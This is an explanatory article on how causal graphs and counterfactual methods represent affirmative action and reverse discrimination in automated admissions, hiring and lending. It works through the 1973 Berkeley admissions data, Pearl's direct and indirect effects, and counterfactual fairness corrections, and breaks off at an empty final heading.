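# Affirmative action and reverse discrimination in automated selection: causal models, arguments and evidence

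## Affirmative action, reverse discrimination and causal graphs: the basic ideas

Affirmative action is deliberate preference or outreach meant to offset a group's disadvantage in the competition for jobs, university places, loans and similar goods. European law calls it positive action. Critics who hold that the preference wrongs members of other groups call it reverse discrimination. For example, a university that adds points to applications from a historically excluded minority may call this affirmative action, while a rejected applicant who would otherwise have had a place may call it reverse discrimination. Either way, the university treats applicants differently according to a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts differential treatment. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

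The dispute began over decisions that people made. Software now makes or prepares many of the same decisions, and a preference in software is often a number that somebody chose.

### How an automated selection system works

An automated selection system turns data about each applicant into a score and accepts those who score above a cut-off. The score is usually a prediction, such as the chance that a student will graduate or a borrower will repay. Some systems compute it with a simple weighted formula. Others use a language model, which reads a job description and a résumé and returns a rating. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) ran eight such models, four of which also read images, on 60,800 constructed résumés.

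When places are limited, the cut-off is the score of the last applicant admitted. Suppose a university has 100 places and the hundredth-best applicant scores 71. If the university adds six points to the scores of one group, some members of that group rise into the top hundred, and each of them displaces someone else. This is why complaints of reverse discrimination are so common in admissions and hiring. A lender with money to spare, by contrast, can approve an extra loan without refusing anyone. Adding six points to a group's scores has the same result as setting that group's cut-off six points lower than everyone else's.

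### A causal graph with five variables

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow, or edge, from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a small one that fits most selection problems. For university admission it reads as follows:

- A, the protected attribute, for example the applicant's race;
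- W, preparation: what the applicant has learned before applying;
- X, the test score;
- D, the decision to admit or reject;
- Y, a later outcome, such as graduation.

The arrows run A → W → X → D → Y, with one more from W to Y, because a well-prepared student is more likely to graduate whatever the admissions office decides. The university sees only X, an imperfect measurement of W. In Lam's version for credit, W is creditworthiness, X is income and credit history, D is the loan decision and Y is default. In hiring, W is qualifications and Y is staff turnover.

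Each arrow is an assumption about the world. The arrow from A to W means that group membership affects preparation, for instance through the schools that were open to the group's children, and it may summarize a whole social history.

W and X are mediators, which means that the protected attribute A can affect the decision D through them. This lets us distinguish three effects of A on D. The direct effect is the change in the decision if the applicant's group were different but preparation and test score stayed the same. The indirect effect is the change if the group stayed the same but preparation and test score took the values they would have had in the other group. The total effect is the change if the group were different and everything downstream changed with it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) illustrates the distinction with an employer who looks at education. Race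 may influence the education an applicant obtains, and so the hiring decision, even if the employer never considers race. Race and hiring can also be correlated through a back-door path, where some other factor influences both, but that correlation is not an effect of race.

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but they need not when selection depends on a cut-off. For example, suppose an applicant scores 62 where the cut-off is 70, and belonging to the other group would add five points through the selector's favour and five through better schooling. Either gain alone would still lead to rejection, so each effect taken separately is zero, but both together would lead to acceptance. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (2020) makes the same point with a drug that works only in combination with a protein that the drug itself activates. Yu and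 colleagues define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so the two add up by construction.

### Reversing an edge, deleting an edge, blocking a path

The five-variable graph has no arrow from A to D. An employer who marks applicants down for their race adds one with a negative sign.

The phrase "reversing the edge" is ambiguous. In graph language it usually means turning the arrow round, so that A → D becomes D → A, which would wrongly imply that the admissions decision changes the applicant's race. In the debate over affirmative action it means introducing a preference for the disadvantaged group. The arrow keeps its direction but the effect changes sign, so membership of the group, which used to lower the chance of acceptance, now raises it.

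Two other changes to the graph are easy to confuse with it. A designer can delete the edge from A to D, which means leaving the protected attribute out of the decision rule; the literature calls this unawareness. Or a designer can block an indirect path by cutting it somewhere between A and D, so that A no longer influences the decision along that route. Suppose that poorer schooling costs members of a group six points on average. The effects on their final score are then:

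| Design | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of four points for the group | −4 | −6 | −10 |
| Deleted edge | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Reversed edge, with a bonus of six points | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Deleted edge and blocked path | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the edge removes the penalty but leaves the schooling gap unchanged. Lam calls the result covert discrimination if the gap stems from past injustice.

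The last two rows both end at zero, but they select different people. Under the bonus, the best scorers in each group win, and a member of the disadvantaged group who went to an excellent school gets the same six points as the rest of the group. There are several ways to block the path. The crudest is a lottery, which cuts the arrow from X to D and ignores every applicant's preparation. A more selective method first sorts the paths. Yu and colleagues separate the influence that runs through education and work experience, which an employer may defend as relevant to the job, from the influence that runs through names and addresses, which mainly reveal the applicant's group. *CausalPre* (2025), a method for cleaning training data, similarly removes the arrows that lead to the outcome label from the protected attribute and from attributes ruled inadmissible, and keeps every other arrow. This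 deletes the direct edge and blocks some indirect paths in a single step.

Data cannot settle which causal paths are admissible, so someone has to decide. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in educational testing, sets two conditions for using causal graphs. The graph must be accurate, and substantive and normative judgments must justify the paths it permits.

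All the designs in the table leave W unchanged. Lam points out that a bonus corrects the decision but preparation still affects the outcome, so a borrower who gets a loan through a preference may still default on it. Outreach and tutoring are also forms of affirmative action, and they act on the arrow from A to W, before any score exists.

In Lam's graphs, the same positive arrow from A to D represents both affirmative action and reverse discrimination. People who attribute the gap in scores to obstacles outside the applicants' control see the bonus as a correction (affirmative action), while people who take the scores at face value see it as a new bias (reverse discrimination). This simplification is useful but coarse, because a person can accept that bad schools caused the whole gap and still object that the rejected applicant was not responsible for them.

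US law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group disproportionately without adequate justification. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) links disparate treatment to the direct effect, and disparate impact to the indirect paths that business need does not justify. On that reading, a six-point bonus may remove a disparate impact but create disparate treatment. Courts resolve this conflict differently depending on the field and the country.

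### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

Direct and total effects can point in opposite directions even when nobody intends it. The best-known example comes from the University of California, Berkeley, whose graduate programmes considered 12,763 applicants in the fall of 1973. The university admitted 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*). When Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed the figures by department in 1975, the disadvantage of women largely disappeared.

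The six largest departments show how. Together they accepted 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%), as R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* reports. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* breaks the figures down:

| Department | Admission rate, women | Admission rate, men | Number of women applying | Number of men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
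| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had a higher acceptance rate than men in four of the six departments, and in department A the gap was twenty percentage points. Their overall rate was lower because of where they applied. Departments A and B accepted more than 60% of their applicants, and just over half of the men applied there, compared with 7% of the women. The remaining women applied to departments that accepted about a third of their applicants or far fewer. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

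In a causal graph, sex influences the choice of department, and the choice of department influences the decision, so department is a mediator. The total effect of being a woman is to lower the admission rate by about 14 percentage points. The University of Pennsylvania page estimates the direct effect by keeping the actual admission rates and assuming that men and women applied to each department in equal numbers. Under that assumption, 43% of women and 39% of men would be admitted. The indirect effect, through the choice of department, is negative and large enough to outweigh women's direct advantage.

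The size of the direct effect depends on whether one holds the men's or the women's pattern of applications fixed. If men had been admitted at the women's rate in each department, about 52% would have been admitted instead of 44.5%. If women had been admitted at the men's rates, about 555 would have been admitted instead of 557. The results differ because most of the women's advantage was in department A, where few women applied.

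These figures are not evidence that Berkeley deliberately preferred women. The test in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) confirms that the difference in department A is too large to put down to chance, but the data don't include the applicants' qualifications. The 108 women who applied to the department may have been stronger candidates on average than the 825 men. The statistician William Kruskal objected more generally at the time that comparing men with women inside one department does not isolate the effect of sex if some hidden factor, such as the state an applicant lives in, influences both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

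Bhadane and colleagues took up Kruskal's objection and asked what could be proved from the figures if hidden factors of this kind are possible. Certain patterns in the data would rule out every model that lacks an arrow from sex to the decision. Bhadane's team drew a million sets of admission probabilities consistent with the six departments' figures and found no such pattern in any of them. The data therefore fit models both with and without the arrow. The researchers concluded that these figures cannot settle whether the admissions were fair, so they cannot establish either a preference for women or a bias against them.

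*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that even if a committee ignored sex completely, one could still judge the outcome unfair because of what shaped applicants' choice of department. Bickel and his colleagues had blamed upbringing and schooling for steering women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Whether one wants to block the path through department choice depends on whether one sees that steering as an injustice or the choice as the applicant's own.

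The Berkeley example has only three variables, and the order of events fixes the direction of most arrows. Datasets with more variables leave more room for disagreement about the graph. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares three standard algorithms for learning causal graphs on UCI Adult, a widely used dataset of incomes. One draws a direct arrow from sex to salary along with several indirect routes. Another also finds a direct route from sex but no route, direct or indirect, from race. The third leaves much of the structure unresolved. An auditor who saw only the second graph could miss a real influence of race on pay, because the graph shows only that this procedure found no route with the variables available.

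## How causal diagrams represent a preference that offsets disadvantage

People can agree on every number in an admissions file and still draw different causal graphs of it. Lam starts from this disagreement and pairs selection rules with beliefs about the data to draw eight graphs, rather than looking for one correct graph. Four of them represent forms of fairness and the other four forms of discrimination.

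The beliefs concern the path from the protected attribute A through preparation W to the test score X. Lam takes the terms "internal attribution" and "external attribution" from attribution theory, the psychology of how people explain events. Explaining a student's bad exam result by a lack of study is an internal attribution, and explaining it by the teaching or the exam is an external one. For a gap between groups, an internal attribution implies that the scores are a fair record, and an external attribution implies that they are biased.

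### Four rules with two names each

A selector can rank applicants on scores alone, add a bonus to the disadvantaged group's scores, subtract a penalty from them, or ignore the scores and draw lots. Lam gives each rule one name for people who think it fair and another for people who think it discriminatory. The signs below show the direct, indirect and total effects of belonging to the disadvantaged group. Lam defines a decision as fair when the total effect is zero.

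| Rule | Name if fair | Direct, indirect, total | Name if unfair | Direct, indirect, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | Unawareness | 0, 0, 0 | Covert discrimination | 0, −, − |
| Bonus | Affirmative action | +, −, 0 | Reverse discrimination | +, 0, + |
| Penalty | Supremacism | −, +, 0 | Overt discrimination | −, 0, − |
| Lottery | Lottery | 0, − and + cancel, 0 | "No" discrimination | 0, +, + |

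Lam uses "supremacism" for cases where an advantaged group penalizes another because it believes earlier preferences inflated the other group's record. "No" discrimination describes how a lottery looks to someone who trusts the scores. To them, it favours the lower-scoring group because it does not distinguish between applicants at all.

In the bonus row, the edge from A to D has a plus under both names. Only the indirect effect differs. It is a minus for people who believe that bias lowered the group's scores and a zero for people who believe the scores are accurate.

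The scores-only rule has an indirect effect of zero under one name and a negative one under the other, although the applicants and decisions are identical, so the indirect effects in this table are not measurements. Lam also gives a table that ignores the beliefs and shows only what happens to the groups. In the short term, a bonus that closes the gap has a positive direct effect, a negative indirect effect and a total effect of zero in that table, whatever it is called. The scores-only rule has a negative total effect, and a penalty makes it more negative.

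Because the table depends on beliefs, Lam's definition of fairness is very permissive. Even a racial penalty counts as fair if the people who impose it believe the group's scores are too high by the right amount. Lam suggests that such a belief might explain the results of a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which employers discriminated between identical résumés with White-sounding and Black-sounding names. This is conjecture, because the experiment recorded employers' responses, not their beliefs. The diagrams help locate a disagreement but cannot show who is right.

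Lam defines unawareness as requiring the decision to be statistically independent of group among equally prepared applicants, and affirmative action as requiring it to be independent of group overall. If the groups differ in average preparation and the selector prefers better-prepared applicants, a rule cannot in general meet both requirements. A lottery meets both because it ignores preparation.

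### A ten-point gap with three explanations

Suppose the disadvantaged group averages 60 on an admissions test and the other group averages 70. The university ranks applicants on a final score, which is the test score plus a bonus of c points for members of the disadvantaged group. Membership has a direct effect of +c on the final score and an indirect effect of −10 through the test score, so the total effect is c − 10. A bonus of 4 leaves a gap of 6 points, a bonus of 10 closes the gap, and a bonus of 14 puts the disadvantaged group 4 points ahead.

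Equal averages do not guarantee equal admission rates. If both groups' final scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 points in one group and 15 in the other, a cut-off of 80 admits about 16% of the first group and 25% of the second.

The ten points could have at least three explanations:

- **A biased test.** Both groups are equally prepared, but the test under-measures one of them by ten points, for example because it relies on vocabulary that the other group hears at home.
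- **An unjust preparation gap.** The test is accurate, and the group is less prepared because of past injustice such as segregated schools.
- **A preparation gap without injustice.** The test is accurate, and the group is less prepared for reasons that the observer does not regard as unjust. Lam mentions one possible mechanism: many Asian immigrants came to the United States to pursue education and careers, so their average partly reflects who chose to move.

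Representing a biased test requires an arrow directly from A to X. Lam's graphs have no such arrow because Lam assumes that the data measure W directly. The arrow from A to W represents both kinds of preparation gap.

A bonus of ten makes the total effect on the final score zero under all three explanations, but the final score does not predict performance equally well under each. Suppose first-year marks equal preparation on average, and two students, one from each group, both score 65. If the test is biased, the student from the disadvantaged group has a preparation of 75 and will get marks about ten points higher than the other student, so the bonus corrects the prediction. If the test is accurate, both students will get about 65, and the bonus raises the prediction for the disadvantaged student to 75, a mark that student is unlikely to reach.

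Outcome data can therefore help to identify a biased test. The researcher compares the later marks of students who had the same test score:

| Explanation | Marks of the disadvantaged group at equal scores, exact test | The same, if the test is partly luck | What a ten-point bonus does to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased test | 10 points higher | 8 points higher | Improves it |
| Unjust preparation gap | Equal | 2 points lower | Worsens it |
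| Preparation gap without injustice | Equal | 2 points lower | Worsens it |

The third column allows for luck in real test scores by assuming that preparation accounts for 80% of the variance within each group. The best guess about a student's preparation then lies between the student's own score and the group's average, so a less prepared group gets slightly lower marks than its scores suggest, even on an unbiased test. This effect can hide a modest bias. If the test under-measured the group by two of the ten points, and preparation explained the other eight, students with equal scores would get equal marks and the bias would not show up in the comparison.

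Another obstacle is that the university sees marks only for the students it admitted, and a lender sees repayments only from the borrowers it approved. Lecturers may also mark one group down, which would bias the outcome itself. A tutoring programme may raise one group's marks after admission.

Lam would use the protected attribute only where the data over-predict a bad outcome, such as default by a borrower who would repay. This is the case of the biased test, but Lam's own diagram of affirmative action shows a different case, in which the bias lies in W.

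Outcome data cannot distinguish the unjust preparation gap from the one that involves no injustice. The two cases have the same graph and the same numbers on every arrow, so they imply the same test scores, decisions and marks. A researcher could add school spending between A and W and estimate how much of the gap runs through it, which would show how the gap arose. But whether that history was unjust, and whether it justifies a preference, are ethical questions.

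Lam's case study of the United States shows how easily the two can be confused. Lam reports that median household wealth in 2021 was $250,400 for White households and $27,100 for Black households. In Lam's account, slavery and segregation harmed past decisions and outcomes, those outcomes left the group less prepared later, and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned overt discrimination without reversing the damage. Lam then argues that affirmative action itself may have prolonged the gap, and cites the argument that the group that benefited most from it has the worst outcomes. This is weak evidence, because a policy aimed at the group furthest behind will have beneficiaries who are behind whether or not it helps them. The claim that affirmative action may have prolonged the gap depends on feedback loops that only long-run data can test.

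Under every explanation, a bonus leaves W unchanged, so its effect on the outcome Y depends on the sizes of the arrows into Y. Lam draws a strong arrow from W and a weak one from D, but does not estimate either. Suppose the ten-point preparation gap is real, each point of preparation adds one point to some later outcome, admission adds five, and the university admits 50% of one group and 20% of the other. The outcome gap is then 11.5 points, and equal admission rates reduce it only to 10. If admission added forty points instead, equal rates would reduce the gap from 22 to 10. If the test is biased, there is no preparation gap, and the bonus would close the outcome gap completely.

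### When direct and indirect effects do not add up

The direct and indirect effects on the final score add up to the total effect, but the effects on a decision with a cut-off may not, as with the applicant who scored 62. Most researchers use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions of these effects. His paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) begins with a US appeals court's test for employment discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same.

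Pearl turns this into a comparison between a reference group, here the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group. The natural direct effect is the change in the admission rate if the university treats reference applicants as members of the disadvantaged group but their preparation stays the same. The natural indirect effect is the change if the university still treats them as members of the reference group but their preparation becomes that of the disadvantaged group.

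Pearl contrasts the natural direct effect with the controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator, here the applicant's score, at a single value for everybody. With a cut-off of 80, a ten-point bonus gets an applicant who scored 75 admitted, but doesn't change the outcome for applicants who scored 60 or 85. The controlled direct effect therefore depends on the score chosen, whereas in a linear model it would be the same at every score.

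Now take the ten-point gap again, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, a bonus of 10 and a cut-off of 80. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of applicants above the cut-off is:

| | Scores of the advantaged group (average 70) | Scores of the disadvantaged group (average 60) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Bonus of ten | 50.0% | 15.9% |

In reality only the disadvantaged group gets a bonus, so both groups have a rate of 15.9% and the total effect is zero. The natural direct effect is 50.0 − 15.9, or +34.1 percentage points, and the natural indirect effect is 2.3 − 15.9, or −13.6 points. These add up to +20.5 points, which differs from the total effect of zero.

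The sum fails because the bonus and preparation interact. A bonus helps only people just below the cut-off, and there are many more of them in a group that averages 70 than in one that averages 60. Pearl proves a relation that always holds: the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, the reverse change gives the disadvantaged group the advantaged group's preparation while it keeps its bonus. This raises its selection rate from 15.9% to 50.0%, a gain of 34.1 points. Subtracting that gain from the direct effect, which is also 34.1 points, gives a total effect of zero. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the total effect equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

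This matters in arguments about how large a preference is. The bonus adds 13.6 points to disadvantaged applicants' chance of admission given their actual preparation, but would add 34.1 if they had the advantaged group's preparation. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one should state whose preparation it assumes. The table also keeps the cut-off at 80, although a bonus would raise the cut-off if the number of places were fixed.

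Pearl uses the indirect effect to predict the preference that would remain if a law forbade employers to ask about sex and nothing else in the application revealed it. In the example, a scores-only rule would leave 2.3% against 15.9%.

The direct effect is easier to measure than the indirect effect. An auditor with access to scoring software can find the direct effect by running the same application twice with only the group changed. The indirect effect depends on how the same applicant would have been prepared in the other group, which nobody can observe. Pearl shows that even a randomized experiment generally cannot identify natural effects without further assumptions, mainly that no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the decision.

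### Decompositions that always balance

One solution is to assign the interaction to one side. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) sets out the two ways to do this. In the admissions example, one gives +34.1 and −34.1, and the other gives +13.6 and −13.6. Each pair adds up to zero, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over the other. Another solution is to report the interaction separately, as *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) does. In the example, this gives +34.1, −13.6 and an interaction of −20.5.

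Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, add a third kind of influence, which they call spurious. It arises when the protected attribute and the decision share a cause but the attribute does not affect the decision. In their invented example, a company hires only people with higher education, and in that society education reduces religious participation. Non-believers get all the jobs, although religion does not affect the decision. In a simulation of 5,000 applicants, the established causal measures showed essentially no effect, and Zhang and Bareinboim's measure of the spurious effect accounted for the whole disparity.

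Their formula expresses the observed gap between groups as the spurious effect plus the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. It holds for any decision rule, including one with a cut-off, and in linear models it reduces to the sum of the three effects. They use it to predict which intervention would narrow a gap most. In a simulated cut-off model, a gap of 35.2 percentage points fell to 27.7 when the direct effect was removed, 30.6 when the indirect effect was removed, and 12.1 when the spurious effect was removed.

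In another of their simulations, the direct and indirect effects were each about 80 percentage points but in opposite directions, which left a gap of less than one point. Affirmative action that closes a gap has the same pattern. Equal admission rates can therefore occur when race has no influence or when it has two large, opposite influences.

Zhang and Bareinboim also give a numerical boundary between affirmative action and reverse discrimination. They call a preference "narrowly tailored", a phrase from US constitutional law, if its direct effect lies between zero and the gap that remains through the indirect and spurious paths. In the ten-point example, any bonus from 0 to 10 qualifies, and a bonus of 14 is reverse discrimination. This boundary depends on the size of the bonus, whereas Lam's depends on what the observer believes about W. Someone who sees no injustice in the preparation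 gap would object to a bonus of 4, but it would still count as narrowly tailored under Zhang and Bareinboim's definition.

They propose a looser condition for cases where the designer can also change the other paths. The new gap must be no larger than the old one in either direction. Taken literally, this would allow a 20-point bonus to offset a ten-point gap, leaving the formerly advantaged group ten points behind.

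Plečko and Bareinboim develop this approach into a general template. The analyst sorts the variables into the protected attribute, common causes, mediators and the outcome, but doesn't have to draw every arrow within each set. The analyst then divides the observed gap among direct, indirect and spurious mechanisms. Their simplified Berkeley model has two fields. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to the sciences, where the admission rate is 80%, and the rest apply to the arts, where it is 10%. Men and women have equal chances of admission within each field. The overall admission rates are 59% for men and 45% for women, and the whole 14-point gap is indirect.

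A causal graph shows which variables may influence which, but not how their effects combine. Plečko and Bareinboim give an alternative equation, consistent with the same graph, in which applying to the sciences raises the chance of admission only for men. With the same numbers, 59% of men and 10% of women would get in, a gap of 49 points. The natural direct effect would be 35 points, and the natural indirect effect would be zero because women would gain nothing by applying to the sciences as often as men do. The other 14 points would come from the interaction between sex and choice of field.

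They also prove that training a model until the overall gap is zero almost never limits the separate effects. Limiting a preference, or the disadvantage it offsets, therefore requires measuring each effect.

### Whether race and sex are separate causes

All these calculations assume modularity, which means that each arrow is a mechanism one could change while the others stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that race and sex do not satisfy this assumption.

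Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with a graph that has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection. Modularity implies that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue and the category "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this makes no sense, because the Mass and the beliefs are part of what being Catholic is. They call such a relation constitutive. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms likewise make up a water molecule, whereas a thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later.

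Hu and Kohler-Hausmann take the same view of sex. The usual graph of the Berkeley admissions shows choice of department as an effect of sex. In their view, part of what sex means in society is that more men apply to mathematics and that people associate mathematics with men. If both sexes applied to mathematics equally, sex would be a different social category, so asking how Berkeley would treat women in that case may not reveal whether it discriminates in this world.

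Their most persuasive example is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The rejection is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it lacks the special wrong of racial or sexual discrimination because attached earlobes have no social consequences. If society had long steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would be a different and more serious act. The direct effect is therefore objectionable because of a social pattern that the graph classifies as an indirect effect.

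This argument gives defenders of affirmative action a way to distinguish a bonus from a penalty. The two differ only in sign in a causal graph, but if the wrong of discrimination depends on a group's social position, adding ten points for a disadvantaged group is not the same kind of act as subtracting them. But the argument also counts against defenders who claim that a ten-point bonus exactly offsets a ten-point disadvantage, because that claim separates group membership from its consequences, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say is impossible.

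The objection challenges the interpretation of the arithmetic more than the arithmetic itself. If a scoring program has a field for group membership, a programmer can change it without changing the test score. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that such changes are easy to make for an individual, but deny that the result isolates the effect of race or sex as a social category.

Building on work by Greiner and Rubin from 2011, Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, treat the decision maker's perception of a person's race or sex, at a particular moment, as the cause. They ask what a recruiter would have decided after perceiving the same applicant as a member of another group. Researchers can test this by changing the name on a résumé, which avoids the problem of imagining the applicant with a different race from birth.

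The choice of moment matters because anything fixed before the perception counts as background, while anything that comes later may be a result of it. Rahmattalabi and Xiang give the example of biased interviewers who score women too low. An analyst who compares men and women with equal interview scores will find no difference in hiring, because the discrimination is already in the scores.

In the ten-point example, this approach gives different answers depending on the moment chosen. If the moment is when the admissions office opens the file, preparation and test score are background, and the only effect of perceived group is the ten-point bonus. The bonus rule then fails Rahmattalabi and Xiang's criterion of causal parity, which requires an average effect of zero, while a scores-only rule passes. If the moment is the child's first day at school, and teachers' perceptions caused the preparation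 gap, the ten-point loss is also an effect of perceived group, and the bonus offsets it.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang acknowledge that choosing a later moment makes the causal estimate more credible but makes it impossible to detect earlier discrimination. They lean towards later moments partly because lawsuits usually concern what one employer did, and they note that an employer who tries to correct for society's past discrimination may face a reverse discrimination suit. An admissions officer who chooses the moment of opening the file has in effect adopted the critic's graph, in which nothing before the decision needs correcting.

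Their approach also relies on assumptions that often fail in selection. One is that the treatment of one applicant does not affect the result for another. They describe a recruiter who has just seen three outstanding women and may look more kindly on the fourth, or may feel obliged to favour a man. The assumption also fails when places are limited, because a bonus for one applicant can displace another. A second assumption is that the groups overlap in their other characteristics. If every woman in the pool has a doctorate and every man has only a master's degree, no method can separate the effect of sex from that of education.

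Estimates of the effect of a perceived attribute also assume that the attribute has no hidden variants. A recruiter may infer race from a name, a postcode or a photograph, and respond differently to each. An estimate that ignores the difference is an average over several treatments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies here too, because a name may suggest class, region and upbringing along with race, and on their account some of those associations are part of what race is. A name experiment can show that employers respond to the combination of things a name suggests, but not how much of the response race alone would produce.

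## Algorithms that correct for disadvantage with counterfactuals

To correct a score for disadvantage, a selector needs an estimate of how the same applicant would have scored as a member of another group. Nobody can observe that score, so it has to come from a causal model. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a test for decision rules. A rule is counterfactually fair if a person's decision would be the same had their protected attribute, and everything it influences, been different. In symbols:

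P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ(a) is the prediction or decision the person gets with their actual attribute a, and Ŷ(a′) is the one they would get if the attribute were a′. X is the rest of their record. The conditions after the bar are the same on both sides because they describe the same person.

### Infer, change, recompute

The calculation needs equations as well as arrows. It also needs background factors, written U, which are influences on a person's record that the protected attribute does not affect. Take the admissions test on which the disadvantaged group averages 60 and the other group 70, and assume that each score is the group's average plus U. For a disadvantaged applicant who scored 65, the three steps are:

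1. **Infer the background factors (abduction).** The applicant scored five points above the group's average, so U is +5.
2. **Change the attribute (action).** Put the applicant in the other group and leave U alone.
3. **Recompute (prediction).** The applicant would have scored 70 + 5 = 75.

A university that ranks applicants on scores alone fails the test, because it would treat this person differently with a score of 65 than with a score of 75. Ranking them on U passes, but the university needs to know each applicant's group to calculate U, and the resulting ranking is the same as with a ten-point bonus.

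Kusner and colleagues use an insurance example to show that leaving out the protected attribute can create bias. Suppose that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car overcharges drivers of that race. Adding race to a linear model subtracts the part of the colour preference that race explains, leaving a measure of aggressiveness.

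This works because race has no effect on accidents in the example. If discrimination by customers makes a group's businesses more likely to fail, a lender whose model includes group membership will predict more defaults for that group, often correctly. Kusner and colleagues exclude this effect too, by allowing the prediction to depend only on U and on variables that group membership does not influence, so the lender knowingly predicts less accurately than it could.

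They describe three ways to build such a predictor, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. The first uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not influence. The second assumes a hidden variable, such as a student's knowledge, and estimates it from the recorded variables. The third writes an equation for each variable and uses the residuals, the parts that race and sex do not explain.

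Kusner and colleagues tested these methods on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and the entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influenced both inputs, so the first method had no inputs it could use. The typical prediction error was 0.873 for a model with every variable, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with the hidden variable and 0.918 with the residuals. The last two, which are the corrected models, had errors 5 to 6% larger than the full model's. The researchers checked fairness on data simulated from their own fitted model, so the experiment shows how much accuracy the corrections lose but does not show that the causal model is right.

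Counterfactual methods compare versions of the same person because an average can hide unfair treatment in opposite directions. A rule that strongly favours half of a group's members and penalizes the other half equally strongly has an average effect of zero.

### Averaging out the attribute and correcting the score

Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, used the same criterion but called it affirmative action. They added a second criterion, equal opportunities, which requires the decision to stay the same if the applicant's sex changes but the test score does not. Equal opportunities requires the direct effect of sex on the decision to be zero, while affirmative action requires the total effect to be zero.

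Their method starts with an ordinary model trained on past decisions and adjusts its output twice. They demonstrate it on simulated admissions data with 5,000 past applicants. In this data, women score slightly lower than men, and the committee also prefers men to women with the same score. A model trained on these decisions learns the committee's preference.

In the first adjustment, the program runs the model on each applicant once as a woman and once as a man. It then averages the two results, weighted by each sex's share of the population, so the applicant's own sex no longer affects the outcome.

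The second adjustment also replaces the test score by

g(s′) + (a − g(s))

Here a is the applicant's test score (not the protected attribute A), s is the applicant's sex, s′ is the sex being tried, and g gives the average score for each sex. The bracket is the abduction step, and adding g(s′) recomputes the score. The program feeds the result into the averaged model for each value of s′ and averages again. The last line of the published algorithm passes on the original score, but the paper's equation requires the corrected one. Code that copies that line would only repeat the first adjustment.

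The chances of admission for three new applicants are:

| Applicant | Sex | Test score | Plain model | After averaging | After correcting the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman | 85 | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| B | Man | 85 | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| C | Woman | 65 | 57% | 69% | 70% |

A, a woman, and B, a man, both score 85, but the plain model puts A 17 percentage points behind. Averaging gives them the same result, which the paper reports as 77 without explaining why it differs from 75.5, the simple average of 67 and 84. The correction then puts A slightly ahead, because it treats 85 as a better result for a woman than for a man. It changes the results only a little because being a man adds just two points to the simulated scores, so A would have scored 87 as a man and B 83 as a woman.

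Suppose that 20% of applicants belong to the disadvantaged group, that the average test scores are again 60 for that group and 70 for the other, and that the chance of admission rises linearly with the score. The formula counts a disadvantaged applicant's score of 65 as 65 with a weight of 0.2 and as 75 with a weight of 0.8, which makes 73. An applicant from the other group with 75 also counts as 73. The correction adds eight points to each disadvantaged applicant's score and subtracts two from everyone else's. These changes cancel out over all applicants, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' proof that the correction leaves the overall admission rate unchanged.

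Averaging and unawareness both remove the direct effect of sex, but they produce different models. If the programmer leaves sex out of the training data, the model gives the test score more weight than the committee did, because men score higher and the committee preferred men. Training with sex included separates the two effects, and averaging afterwards removes the direct effect of sex. Wang and colleagues prove that, of all the rules with no direct effect, the averaged one is closest to the original model.

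### Results on income, credit and reoffending data

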